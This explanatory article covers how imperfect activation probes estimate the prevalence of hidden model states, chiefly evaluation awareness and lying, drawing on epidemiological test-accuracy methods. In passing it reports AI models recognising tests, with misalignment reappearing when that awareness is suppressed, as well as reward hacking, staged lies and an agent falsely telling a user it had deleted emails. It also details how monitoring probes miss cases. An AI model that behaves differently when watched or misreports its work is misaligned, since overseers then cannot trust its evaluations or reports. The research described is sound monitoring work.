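# Estimating how often hidden model states occur using imperfect probes

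## Why a probe's count is not a prevalence

The prevalence of a condition is the share of a population that has it at a given time. Epidemiologists estimate prevalence for diseases, usually with tests that make some mistakes. Researchers who study large language models now publish similar estimates, in which the population is a set of transcripts or responses and the condition is an internal state of the model, called the target state. They look for this state with a detector that works on the numbers inside the model rather than on the text it writes. One much-studied target state is evaluation awareness, in which the model represents its situation as a test, whether or not it says so.

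A language model converts text into long lists of numbers called activations, transforms them layer by layer, and turns the result back into words. Nobody can identify a target state by looking at the raw activations, so researchers build probes to detect it.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that turns an activation into a score. To build a linear probe, researchers collect activations from texts where they believe the state is present and texts where they believe it is absent. They then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that the score, w·h + b for an activation h, tends to be higher when the state is present. The probe flags any activation that scores at or above a chosen threshold.

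A sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, called a sparse feature, is active on few inputs, and researchers name it afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most. If a feature is named something like "this is a test", its strength can serve as a score. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that naming features is sometimes difficult and that the dictionaries have unpredictable gaps. A state may therefore have no feature of its own.

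The paper introduces the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of models. One translates an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, and the paper's NLAs recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The texts are readable largely because both models are first trained on ordinary summaries. To get a count from an NLA, a person or another model has to decide whether each text expresses the target state.

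These tools are already in use, with reservations. Writing for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Lindsey (2026) said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that monitoring a model's activations has become more urgent because more of its reasoning may now go unwritten. According to *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), an account of that update by the Chinese news site 新浪网, Anthropic thinks such methods can find problems that text-only monitors may miss, but are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. In its *Technical primer* (2026), published the same week, the UK's AI Security Institute said of the wider field that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

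### Single detections and rates

Much of this monitoring is meant to catch individual cases. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), activation probes are the bottom layer of the company's internal monitoring, with a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response above them. Anthropic and Google also use probes to detect misuse, according to the newsletter *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*. In a layered system, a false alarm takes some reviewing time, and then a later layer can dismiss it.

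How far we can trust an alignment test's score depends on how often the model recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misalignment fell to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising the tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that when researchers subtracted a direction associated with evaluation awareness from the activations, misalignment reappeared at roughly 8%. If the model recognised only 2% of a test as a test, the score needs little adjustment, but if it recognised 40%, the score is weak evidence of how the model behaves outside tests.

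Rates also let us compare tests with ordinary use, or an artificial scenario with a more realistic rewrite of it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for example, reports signs of evaluation awareness on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and on less than 1% of ordinary chats. The same questions arise for other states, such as reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by gaming the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for an internal signal that accompanies it. But no reviewer removes the false alarms from a published percentage, so the figure includes them and omits the missed cases.

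### The two-by-two table

Take 10,000 transcripts, of which 145 are in the target state. A probe with a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 1% goes over all of them. On average it flags about 102 of the 145, and about 98 of the other 9,855. (The exact expectations are 101.5 and 98.55; the whole numbers used here add up to the 200 flags.)

| | In the state | Not in the state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
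| Flagged | 102 | 98 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 43 | 9,757 | 9,800 |
| Total | 145 | 9,855 | 10,000 |

All the basic quantities are ratios of cells in this table. The unit, the thing counted once, is here a transcript.

- Sensitivity is the share of units in the state that the probe flags, 102 of 145. Machine-learning papers also call it recall or the true-positive rate.
- The false-positive rate is the share of units not in the state that the probe flags anyway, 98 of 9,855. Specificity is one minus this rate, so 99%.
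- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged units that really are in the state, 102 of 200, or about half.
- Apparent prevalence is the share of all units that the probe flags, 200 of 10,000, or 2%.
- True prevalence is the share of all units in the state, 145 of 10,000, or 1.45%.

An analyst with real transcripts sees only the last column, which shows the 200 flags but not their split into 102 and 98, or the figure of 145. The difficulty is serious for evaluation awareness, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that they cannot observe the model's underlying beliefs and so cannot check their measurements against ground truth.

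The error rates in the example are realistic for a good detector. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after responding. This method makes the same two kinds of error as a probe. At a 1% false-positive rate, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful by that standard, about 93% of the method's flags would still be false alarms.

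### Too high and too low

The count of 200 exceeds the truth by 55, which is the 98 false alarms minus the 43 misses. This holds in general. False alarms push a count up, misses pull it down, and the count comes out right only when the two happen to cancel. In the form that Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, give it, with the false-positive rate written for one minus specificity:

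apparent prevalence = sensitivity × true prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − true prevalence)

The right side of the equation has three unknowns (true prevalence, sensitivity and false-positive rate), and a count supplies only one number. An apparent prevalence of 2% fits the running example, but it also fits a population with no cases and a false-positive rate of 2%, or one where 4% of units are in the state and the probe catches half of them with no false positives. The flags alone cannot distinguish these possibilities. If sensitivity and false-positive rate are known, the equation can be solved for true prevalence, which is the standard correction.

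A probe's count tends to be too high when the state is rare, because false alarms can occur on so many units. If the state is common, the risk is that missed cases make the count too low. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 transcripts are in the state, and the probe has a false-positive rate of 1% but a sensitivity of only 50%. It flags 2,000 true cases and 60 false ones, so the apparent prevalence is 20.6% when the true one is 40%. About 97% of the flags are correct, so a reviewer who checked a sample of them would probably trust the probe, even though its count is only about half the true number.

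A single probe's count can overstate or understate how often a state occurs. The table below uses the running example's error rates and varies only how common the state is.

| True prevalence | Flags per 10,000 | Apparent prevalence | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1.0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 107 | 1.1% | 7% |
| 1.45% | 200 | 2.0% | 51% |
| 10% | 790 | 7.9% | 89% |
| 40% | 2,860 | 28.6% | 98% |

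False alarms and misses are equal in number at a true prevalence of about 3.2%. The count is too high when prevalence is below that level and too low when it is above. Near the top of the table, the count barely changes with the true prevalence. Going from no cases to ten in 10,000 adds seven flags to about a hundred false alarms.

### Base rates

The last column of that table shows the effect of the base rate, meaning how common the state was before anyone ran the probe. Positive predictive value is the true flags divided by all flags:

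positive predictive value = sensitivity × true prevalence ÷ apparent prevalence

It therefore depends on both the probe and the population, so a value measured on one set of transcripts does not carry over to another with a different share of cases.

Medicine has learned this repeatedly. Brownstein and Chen (2021), in *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*, worked out what a positive antibody test meant in places with different levels of past infection. With 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, 91.3% of positives were correct where 10% of people had been infected, and 49% where 1% had. For a weaker test, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the figure at 1% prevalence was 7.5%. (Their wording can mislead: they use "false positive rate" for the share of positive results that are wrong, which is one minus the positive predictive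 value. In the usual sense, the rate for the better test is 1% everywhere.)

Lewis and Torgerson work through a smaller case, a farm of 118 cattle in a part of England where bovine tuberculosis is rare. One animal tests positive on a skin test, which puts the herd's estimated prevalence at just under 1%. Where the disease is confirmed, government policy calls for a blood test on the rest of the herd. That test has a respectable sensitivity of 90.9% and specificity of 96.5%, but an animal that tests positive on it has only about a 20% chance of being infected.

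For a rare state, lowering the false-positive rate improves the positive predictive value more than raising the sensitivity does. In the running example, a probe that caught all 145 cases would raise the positive predictive value from 51% to only about 60%. Halving the false-positive rate to 0.5% without changing the sensitivity would raise it to 67%.

This problem is not new, but even epidemiologists have not always corrected for it. Lewis and Torgerson cite a review of 69 prevalence studies that had no error-free reference test. None of the studies estimated true prevalence or indicated how accurate its tests were.

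### Why AUROC does not help

Papers on probes often summarise performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen unit in the state than to a randomly chosen unit not in it, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking.

A high AUROC shows that a probe separates cases from non-cases well, but it can't be converted into a prevalence. AUROC is calculated by comparing the scores of one case and one non-case at a time, so it doesn't depend on how many of each there are. A set with 145 cases in 10,000 and a set with 5,000 in 10,000 have the same AUROC, apart from sampling noise, if cases have the same score distribution in both sets and so do non-cases.

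AUROC also does not determine a probe's sensitivity or false-positive rate at the threshold that produced the count, and the correction needs both. Suppose one probe gives every transcript in the state a score of 0.8, gives 2% of the other transcripts 0.9, and scores the rest lower. Its AUROC is 0.98. With the threshold at 0.8, in the running example it flags all 145 transcripts in the state and 197 others, for an apparent prevalence of 3.4%. A second probe ranks 98% of the transcripts in the state above all the others and the remaining 2% below them. Its AUROC is also 0.98. With the threshold set between that 98% and the other transcripts, it flags 142 transcripts, all correctly, for an apparent prevalence of 1.4%.

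### Four sources of error

False alarms, misses, the choice of threshold and drift can all make a count wrong. False alarms and misses come partly from the instruments. As Anthropic warns, NLA texts sometimes include details that are not in the transcript, and a made-up suspicion of being tested would add to a count of evaluation awareness. NLAs also generate hundreds of tokens (the word fragments that models process) for every activation they translate, which makes it impractical to run one over every token of a long transcript. A state that appears only at the unread tokens is then missed.

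The threshold determines how many errors of each kind the probe makes. Suppose that the probe's scores in the running example follow two bell curves of equal width, one for each group. A stricter threshold that lowers the false-positive rate to 0.1% also lowers sensitivity to about 41%, and the probe flags 69 transcripts, or 0.7%. A looser threshold with a false-positive rate of 5% has a sensitivity of about 89%, and the probe flags 621 transcripts, or 6.2%. So the same probe can flag 0.7%, 2% or 6.2% of the same transcripts, depending on a threshold that may not be reported with the headline figure.

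Drift is a change in a fixed probe's error rates because the model or its inputs have changed. Lewis and Torgerson stress that a test's accuracy is specific to the population it was measured on. A new version of the model can amount to a new population for a probe. If a model update raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 2% and changed nothing else, the probe in the running example would flag about 299 transcripts instead of 200. The apparent prevalence would rise from 2% to 3%, even though 145 transcripts would be in the state both before and after the update.

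## Deciding what is counted

In the running example, 145 of 10,000 transcripts are in the target state. For that figure to have a definite meaning, researchers need to decide what must be happening inside the model for a transcript to qualify, whether to count transcripts rather than tokens or users, and which transcripts belong in the 10,000. They need to do this before correcting for errors, because these decisions determine the number that the correction is meant to recover.

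### What a flag is evidence of

"The model is aware of being tested" can mean several things. The weakest claim is that a classifier can use the model's activations to guess, better than chance, whether a prompt comes from a test. A stronger claim is that, while the model reads a given prompt, something in its activations represents being tested, and not just some property that tests tend to have. The strongest claim is that this representation influences what the model does.

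A probe's flag directly supports only the claim about information. It shows that an activation resembles those that researchers labelled positive when they built the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists several ways the stronger claims can still be false. The probe may detect a feature that merely correlates with the target, later layers may never use what the probe reads, and a flexible enough probe can fit noise.

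Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe can read from a model and what affects the model's output. They took a linear probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model from Google, and broke it down into sparse features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligns with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer is to each. The top 100 features on each list had only 12 in common. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements. Removing 16 that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Much of what this probe weights most heavily therefore has little effect on the answer.

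Conversely, a low probe score doesn't prove that a part of the model has no effect on its output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects and found that replacing some activations changed the model's answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from them.

To show that a direction influences behaviour, researchers have to intervene on the activations, as in the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which subtracting a direction brought misalignment back. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Pushing the model's activations along a test-related direction at three layers changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while random directions had no such effect. Such experiments show that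 a direction can affect behaviour, but not that it did so in every transcript a probe flags.

### Awareness or formatting

Evaluation awareness concerns what the model represents, so a probe for it has to respond to the test itself rather than to features that usually accompany tests. The most obvious of these is formatting. Benchmark questions often have lettered answer options and a rigid layout, and a probe could distinguish them from chats by the layout alone.

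Devbunova (2026) checked this in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* by varying the format and origin of prompts independently on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The benchmark questions came from three standard test sets, and the ordinary requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Another model rewrote ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, under instructions not to mention a test. The casual test prompts were the opening lines of dialogues from a conversational benchmark.

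A "standard" probe was trained on benchmark questions in their usual format and casual user requests of similar length. A "paired" probe was trained on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of each group that each probe classified as a test.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions, usual format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
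| Test prompts, casual form | 0% | 100% |
| User requests, casual form | 0% | 0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe flagged nearly all the rewritten user requests and none of the casual test prompts. It flagged almost nothing when the rewrite changed only the tone, making it formal and academic, so it was responding to layout rather than style. Devbunova concludes only that probes built in the usual way fail to isolate evaluation awareness, not that models lack it.

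Whether the 94.5% is an error rate depends on the labels, which record where a prompt came from, something the model can't see. A question with four lettered options looks like a test, and the model may well represent it as one even if it came from a user. The opening line of a casual dialogue contains little to suggest a test, so the standard probe's 0% there could accurately describe the model. The paired probe's 100% on the same lines is harder to explain as awareness, and that probe may have learned to recognise the dataset instead.

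Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) had earlier reported a more encouraging result in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, using a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They took pairs of identical questions, such as whether the model knows it is being evaluated, with the answer "yes" in one copy and "no" in the other. Their chosen probe used the average difference in activations between the two answers as its direction, and scored a prompt by averaging over its tokens. On a public set of 400 test and deployment prompts, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for a count of special characters. With the threshold set on those prompts, it also did well on other collections of benchmark questions and real user prompts.

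The probe generalised mostly to datasets where tests still look like tests, and a layout detector would transfer to those too. Nguyen and colleagues found that it also gave test-like scores to real users' maths questions when these resembled benchmark problems, which suggests that it may respond to surface features. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, later trained a simple classifier using only which words a prompt contains, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993 on the same 400 prompts. The comparison doesn't show that the probe relies only on surface wording, because the classifier learned from the set's own labels and the probe did not. Still, the classifier's result means that a high score on this set is weak evidence that a probe detects anything deeper.

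Formatting may matter less in larger models. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models whether a prompt was a test and why. Below 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons the models gave. Around 12 billion, they made up about 60%, and most of the rest was recognition of known benchmarks or reasoning about the purpose of the prompt. The stated reasons may not match the computation behind the answers, and all six models are far smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Devbunova's percentages can't be assumed to hold for frontier models, but no one has shown that the problem disappears there.

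If the labels are wrong, correcting for the probe's errors gives a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Suppose a company validates the standard probe on benchmark questions and casual chats, and finds a sensitivity of 98.8% and a false-positive rate of 0%. It then runs the probe on user traffic in which 5% of prompts are multiple-choice homework questions and the model never suspects a test. The probe flags about 4.7% of prompts, and correcting for missed cases raises the estimate to about 4.8%. With a million prompts, the sampling error is tiny. The company has accurately estimated how many prompts look like benchmark questions, but the prevalence of the target state, suspecting a test, is zero.

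Better labels come from prompts that differ in the target state and in as little else as possible. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from pairs of prompts, one telling the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. Even then, a probe built from a single wording partly detects that wording. Noël wrapped identical tasks in 36 combinations of test-like and ordinary framings and computed a direction from each. Two directions computed from the same framings on different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.37 for directions from different framings.

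Different measures of evaluation awareness also don't rank models consistently. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures across as many as 37 open models, and only 1 of the 15 pairwise correlations was statistically significant. A report that gives a rate therefore needs to state which measure produced it.

### From tokens to transcripts

A probe can score every token, but people usually want the rate for a larger unit, such as a response or a transcript. A common rule flags the whole unit if any reading inside it reaches the threshold. Under this rule, each additional reading is another chance for a false alarm.

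Suppose that a transcript not in the target state gives n readings, each with false-positive rate p, and that the errors are independent. One reading stays below the threshold with probability 1 − p, and all n do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one false alarm is whatever remains:

false-positive rate per transcript = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a paper mainly about setting alarm thresholds, Gao (2026) calculates the rate for a whole unit when the rate per reading is 5%. The unit's rate is 22.6% with 5 readings, 40.1% with 10, and 64.2% with 20.

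In practice the errors are rarely independent, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. Without any assumption about dependence, Gao shows only that

p ≤ false-positive rate per transcript ≤ min(1, np)

If each of the n readings in a transcript has a false-alarm rate of p, the false-alarm rate for whole transcripts is p when the readings all give false alarms together or not at all. It is np when no transcript has more than one false alarm, because the separate chances then add up. For ten readings at 5%, the rate could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. More token-level data won't narrow that range unless someone also looks at how errors cluster within transcripts. If the headline figure counts transcripts, it is simpler to measure the error rate on whole transcripts.

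The 1% false-positive rate in the running example is per transcript. If each transcript had 1,000 tokens with independent errors, the probe would need a per-token false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 to achieve that.

The any-reading rule is also more likely to flag a long transcript by mistake than a short one. At a false-positive rate of 1% per reading, independent errors would flag 4.9% of chats with 5 readings each and 86.6% of coding sessions with 200 readings each, even if neither group contained any cases. Comparing the two groups is fair only if their transcripts have the same number of readings, or if the analyst measures the error rates separately for each group.

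Veterinary epidemiologists have the same problem with herds. *Towards Risk-Based Test Protocols* considers a tuberculosis test that wrongly flags 1 healthy cow in 1,000. The chance of exactly one false positive is about 1 in 20 in a disease-free herd of 50 and about 1 in 3 in a disease-free herd of 600. The chance of at least one false positive in the larger herd is 45%, by the formula above.

Sensitivity per transcript is even less stable. *Serological Patterns of Brucellosis, Leptospirosis and Q Fever in Bos indicus Cattle* explains that a herd's false-positive rate depends only on the test and the number of animals sampled, but the chance of detecting an infected herd also depends on how many of its animals are infected. With ten animals sampled for brucellosis, that chance was 84% if 15% of the herd had antibodies and 91% if 20% did. Similarly, a probe will more easily detect a transcript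 in which the model suspects a test throughout than one in which the suspicion lasts a sentence, so a sensitivity measured on obvious cases will be too high for brief ones.

### Any, maximum, mean or share

Flagging a transcript if any token reaches the threshold is the same as comparing its maximum score with the threshold. Other rules can flag entirely different transcripts. For example, one transcript of 1,000 tokens might have 10 tokens that score 0.9 and 990 that score 0.1, while every token in another scores 0.4. The first has a maximum of 0.9 and a mean of 0.108; the second has 0.4 for both. A maximum rule with a threshold of 0.5 flags only the first transcript, and a mean rule with a threshold of 0.3 flags only the second. An analyst could instead report the share of tokens that score at least 0.5, which is 1% for the first transcript and 0% for the second.

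The any-token rule suits estimates of whether the model suspected a test at any point, while the share of tokens suits estimates of how much of the text it suspected one for. A mean score is harder to interpret because a brief strong signal and a long weak one can produce the same value.

The choice has large effects on long inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on long ones. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averaged over tokens flagged 0.5% of the harmless prompts but missed 99% of the long attacks, because the harmful request was a tiny part of the text. One of the probes that used maxima missed no attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless prompts. A compromise, taking the highest average over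 any ten-token window, missed 3% and flagged 1.2%. The probes also differed in other ways, so the rule for combining token scores doesn't explain all of the difference in error rates.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists further options, including reading only the last token and taking a weighted average in which the probe learns which tokens to emphasise. A direction that works with one scoring rule may not work with another. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), researchers fitted directions at the last token, then scored every token and took the maximum. AUROC fell in all six comparisons, by as much as 0.10. The paper attributes the drop to the mismatch between fitting and scoring rather than to token-level scoring itself.

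### Which transcripts, and how much each one counts

A model's rate of evaluation awareness depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic found signs of it 26% of the time on a coding benchmark, 16% of the time in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, and less than 1% of the time in ordinary chats on claude.ai. Pooling the two test suites would give 21% if they were equally large, but 25% if the coding benchmark supplied nine-tenths of the transcripts.

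The figure for ordinary use covers only conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to train on. Users who opt in may use the model differently from those who don't, and developers who reach it through their own software aren't on the website. Suppose opted-in chats were 60% of all traffic, with a prevalence of 0.5%, and the prevalence in the rest was 3%. The prevalence in all traffic would be 1.5%, three times the opted-in figure, and a larger sample of opted-in chats would not reveal the difference.

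Even within one population, an analyst has to decide how much weight to give each transcript. For example, one developer might run 900 automated transcripts of 500 tokens each, 180 of them in the target state. Another 100 people might each produce one 5,000-token transcript, with one of the 100 in the state.

| What gets equal weight | Calculation | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Each transcript | 181 of 1,000 | 18.1% |
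| Each token, counted by its transcript's state | 95,000 of 950,000 | 10.0% |
| Each user, by share of transcripts in the state | (0.2 + 1) ÷ 101 | 1.2% |
| Each user, by whether any transcript is in the state | 2 of 101 | 2.0% |

All four figures are correct, and none involves probe error. The transcript figure suits questions about the model's workload, and the user figures suit questions about what people typically encounter. Weighting by tokens makes long transcripts count for more, which matters if the concern is how much of its output the model wrote while in the state.

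Published statistics about AI use already show how a rate depends on what is counted. heise online's news report *ChatGPT* gives OpenAI's estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users, but 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of problems such as psychosis or mania. The user figure is seven times the message figure, and neither can replace the other because they measure different quantities.

Medical statisticians make the same distinction in trials that assign whole clinics or hospitals to a treatment, where they can weight either every patient or every hospital equally. *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2023) explains that the two results can differ when outcomes depend on hospital size, and that a method for estimating one may be biased for the other. *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a consensus statement on such trials, treats the weighting as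 part of defining what the trial measures. For transcripts, the difference is likely to be large when a few heavy users run automated jobs.

Heavy users also reduce how much a sample can tell us. Transcripts from the same user, prompt template or task tend to resemble each other, so the hundredth one adds less information than the first. If every group contributes m transcripts, and any two transcripts in a group have correlation ρ in whether the probe flags them, the variance of the estimated share is larger than for independent transcripts by a factor of

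1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose the running example's 10,000 transcripts were 100 runs of each of 100 templates, with a correlation of 0.2. The factor would be 20.8, so the sample would be equivalent to about 480 independent transcripts. The 95% margin of error on the apparent prevalence of 2% would grow from about 0.3 percentage points to about 1.3. Adding new templates would help a lot. More runs of the same templates would barely help, since even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 500 independent transcripts. Samples in real studies can shrink in the same way. For example, one of Gao's test sets has 602 usable readings from only 82 distinct cases.

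## Measuring a probe's error rates

The running example assumes a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 1%. For a real probe, researchers must estimate both rates before correcting a count. They run the probe on a validation set, which is a set of transcripts with reference labels (the best available judgments of whether each is in the target state). If the probe flags 140 of 200 transcripts labelled as in the state, and 10 of 1,000 labelled as not in it, the estimates are 70% and 1%. Both have sampling error, but the error in the 1% is larger relative to its size because it is based on only ten flagged transcripts.

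The estimated error rates hold only for the threshold, unit and rule for combining token scores used to measure them, so the count has to use the same ones. The validation transcripts should also be kept out of the probe's training data, because a classifier usually does better on examples it was trained on.

The main difficulty in measuring a probe's error rates is labeling the examples. Virologists can check an antibody test on blood from people with a confirmed infection, but nobody has a better instrument than the probe for checking whether a model suspects it is being tested. Researchers therefore infer the state from observable evidence, such as the model's instructions, its training, its answers to other questions, or a habit associated with the state.

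### Evidence that a model believes something

Much of the work on this problem concerns lying. A false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false. Labelling lies is therefore difficult in the same way as labelling evaluation awareness, because someone has to decide what the model believed at the time.

In *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues set out explicit rules for this. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts, each labelled by whether it contains a "knowing falsehood". A transcript qualifies if the model's final response asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false. Any of three kinds of evidence can establish the belief:

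- Contextual evidence: something earlier in the transcript, such as the output of a tool, clearly supports the fact that the model goes on to contradict.
- Neutral elicitation: the model contradicts the fact under some pressure or incentive, but states it with high probability once researchers remove the pressure and change as little else as possible.
- Training-instilled belief: the model did well on training data that it could only have mastered by internalising the fact.

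FIBS relies on contextual evidence and widely known facts, so anyone who reads a transcript can check its label, and the same transcript can be used for many models. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong (95% interval: 0.57% to 0.99%), based on a comparison with the verdicts of Claude Fable 5, which applied a similar definition. This estimate measures how often a capable reader of the transcript disagrees with the label, so it misses cases where the fact was in the transcript but the model didn't register it.

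Even a small share of wrong labels matters when the false-positive rate is low. Suppose that a share e of the transcripts labelled as not in the state really are in it, and that the probe flags them as often as any other true case:

measured false-positive rate = (1 − e) × false-positive rate + e × sensitivity

For a probe with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, an e of 0.74% raises the measured false-positive rate to about 1.7%. The same share of errors among the positive labels would lower the measured sensitivity only from 90% to 89.3%. Label errors therefore distort the false-positive rate more than the sensitivity, and the false-positive rate matters more when the state is rare.

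### Instructions, roleplay and changed beliefs

The easiest way to get labels is to instruct the model to be honest or deceptive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a widely used recipe for deception probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Researchers write two copies of a prompt, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive person. They insert the same factual statement as the model's response to both, then fit a probe to distinguish the two sets of activations. Because the response is identical in both copies, the probe can't use its wording to tell them apart. Researchers also leave out the last five tokens so that the probe can't rely on whether the statement turned out to be true.

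The label in this recipe records which instruction the model received, not whether the model then intended to deceive anyone. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers often can't tell whether a model has that intent. They focus on strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. To validate a detector for it, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues think the field doesn't yet have them.

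One of their examples comes from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether a facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false answer, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as a novelist would. MASK would label the response dishonest. But if the model regarded the exchange as fiction, it may not have been trying to deceive anyone, in which case a perfect deception detector should not flag the response.

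Smith and colleagues also asked Google's models whether MASK prompts were likely to appear in real use. All but one of the models rated most of the MASK scenarios much less plausible than a control set of prompts from real developers. When asked who had probably written a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher. A probe fitted to staged lies may partly learn to detect evaluation awareness if the lying examples look more like tests than the honest ones do.

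An instruction can also make a label wrong by changing what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the plain instruction may have changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest answer labeled as a lie.

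### Asking elsewhere, and checking the record

Neutral elicitation avoids some of these problems by finding out what a particular model believes before applying any pressure. In one FIBS test, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model general-knowledge questions ten times each and kept only those it answered the same way every time. They then added a hint pointing to a different answer and, if the model switched, labelled its new answer a lie. This label assumes that the model still believes its original answer, but the hint also gives it a reason to change that belief.

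Errors in a test's answer key can make its labels wrong. The Harm Pressure Choice test asks models multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects and labels an answer as a lie if the model gets it wrong only when the prompt makes the harm obvious. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had another model check the answer key for responses by Llama-3.3-70B. It disagreed with the key for 13% of the responses labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies. A disputed key doesn't always mean the label is wrong, since a model can sincerely believe a mistaken answer. But if 34% of the responses labelled as lies were not lies, a probe with a true sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% would appear to have a sensitivity of about 60%.

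With software agents, researchers can check a model's reports against a record of what the computer did. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment applications, with some pressure to cut corners. An automated judge then checked each model's reports to the user against the execution record. The judge had to cite evidence, and it could count a fact as known to the model only after the turn in which the model received it. In one case, a model ran out of its search quota and deleted nothing, but told the user that it had deleted all the eligible emails.

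This makes the labels much easier to verify, but they describe the report rather than the model's internal state. The paper defines deception by what a report would lead the user to think, regardless of the model's intent. A model that carelessly assumes its commands worked can produce the same false report as one that knows they failed. The probes also read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, as it processed transcripts written by Gemini models. Such a probe may detect that GLM represents the report as false, which is useful for monitoring, but it doesn't measure Gemini's internal state.

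### Models trained to hold a belief

Researchers can also train a model to have a secret they chose. They call such a model a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. If the training worked, they know the secret and can test whether a probe detects it.

The training may not work. Smith and colleagues discuss a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice, which may have learned only a reflex, with no view about what Alice will come to think. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

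They then trained 13 organisms of their own from versions of Qwen with 27 billion parameters. Some were trained to believe that the user was female, or male, and to deny knowing it. To check that these organisms had learned more than a memorised denial, the researchers set tasks that depended on the user's gender indirectly, such as a French translation in which the grammar reveals the speaker's gender. Organisms based on the older Qwen version acted on the trained belief in 60% of these cases, and those based on the newer version did so in 78%. An earlier organism from another team, trained to believe the user was female, still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

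Cooney and colleagues point out a circularity in this validation, because showing that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection. They kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning revealed the belief, so their test leaves out any lie that available methods can't detect.

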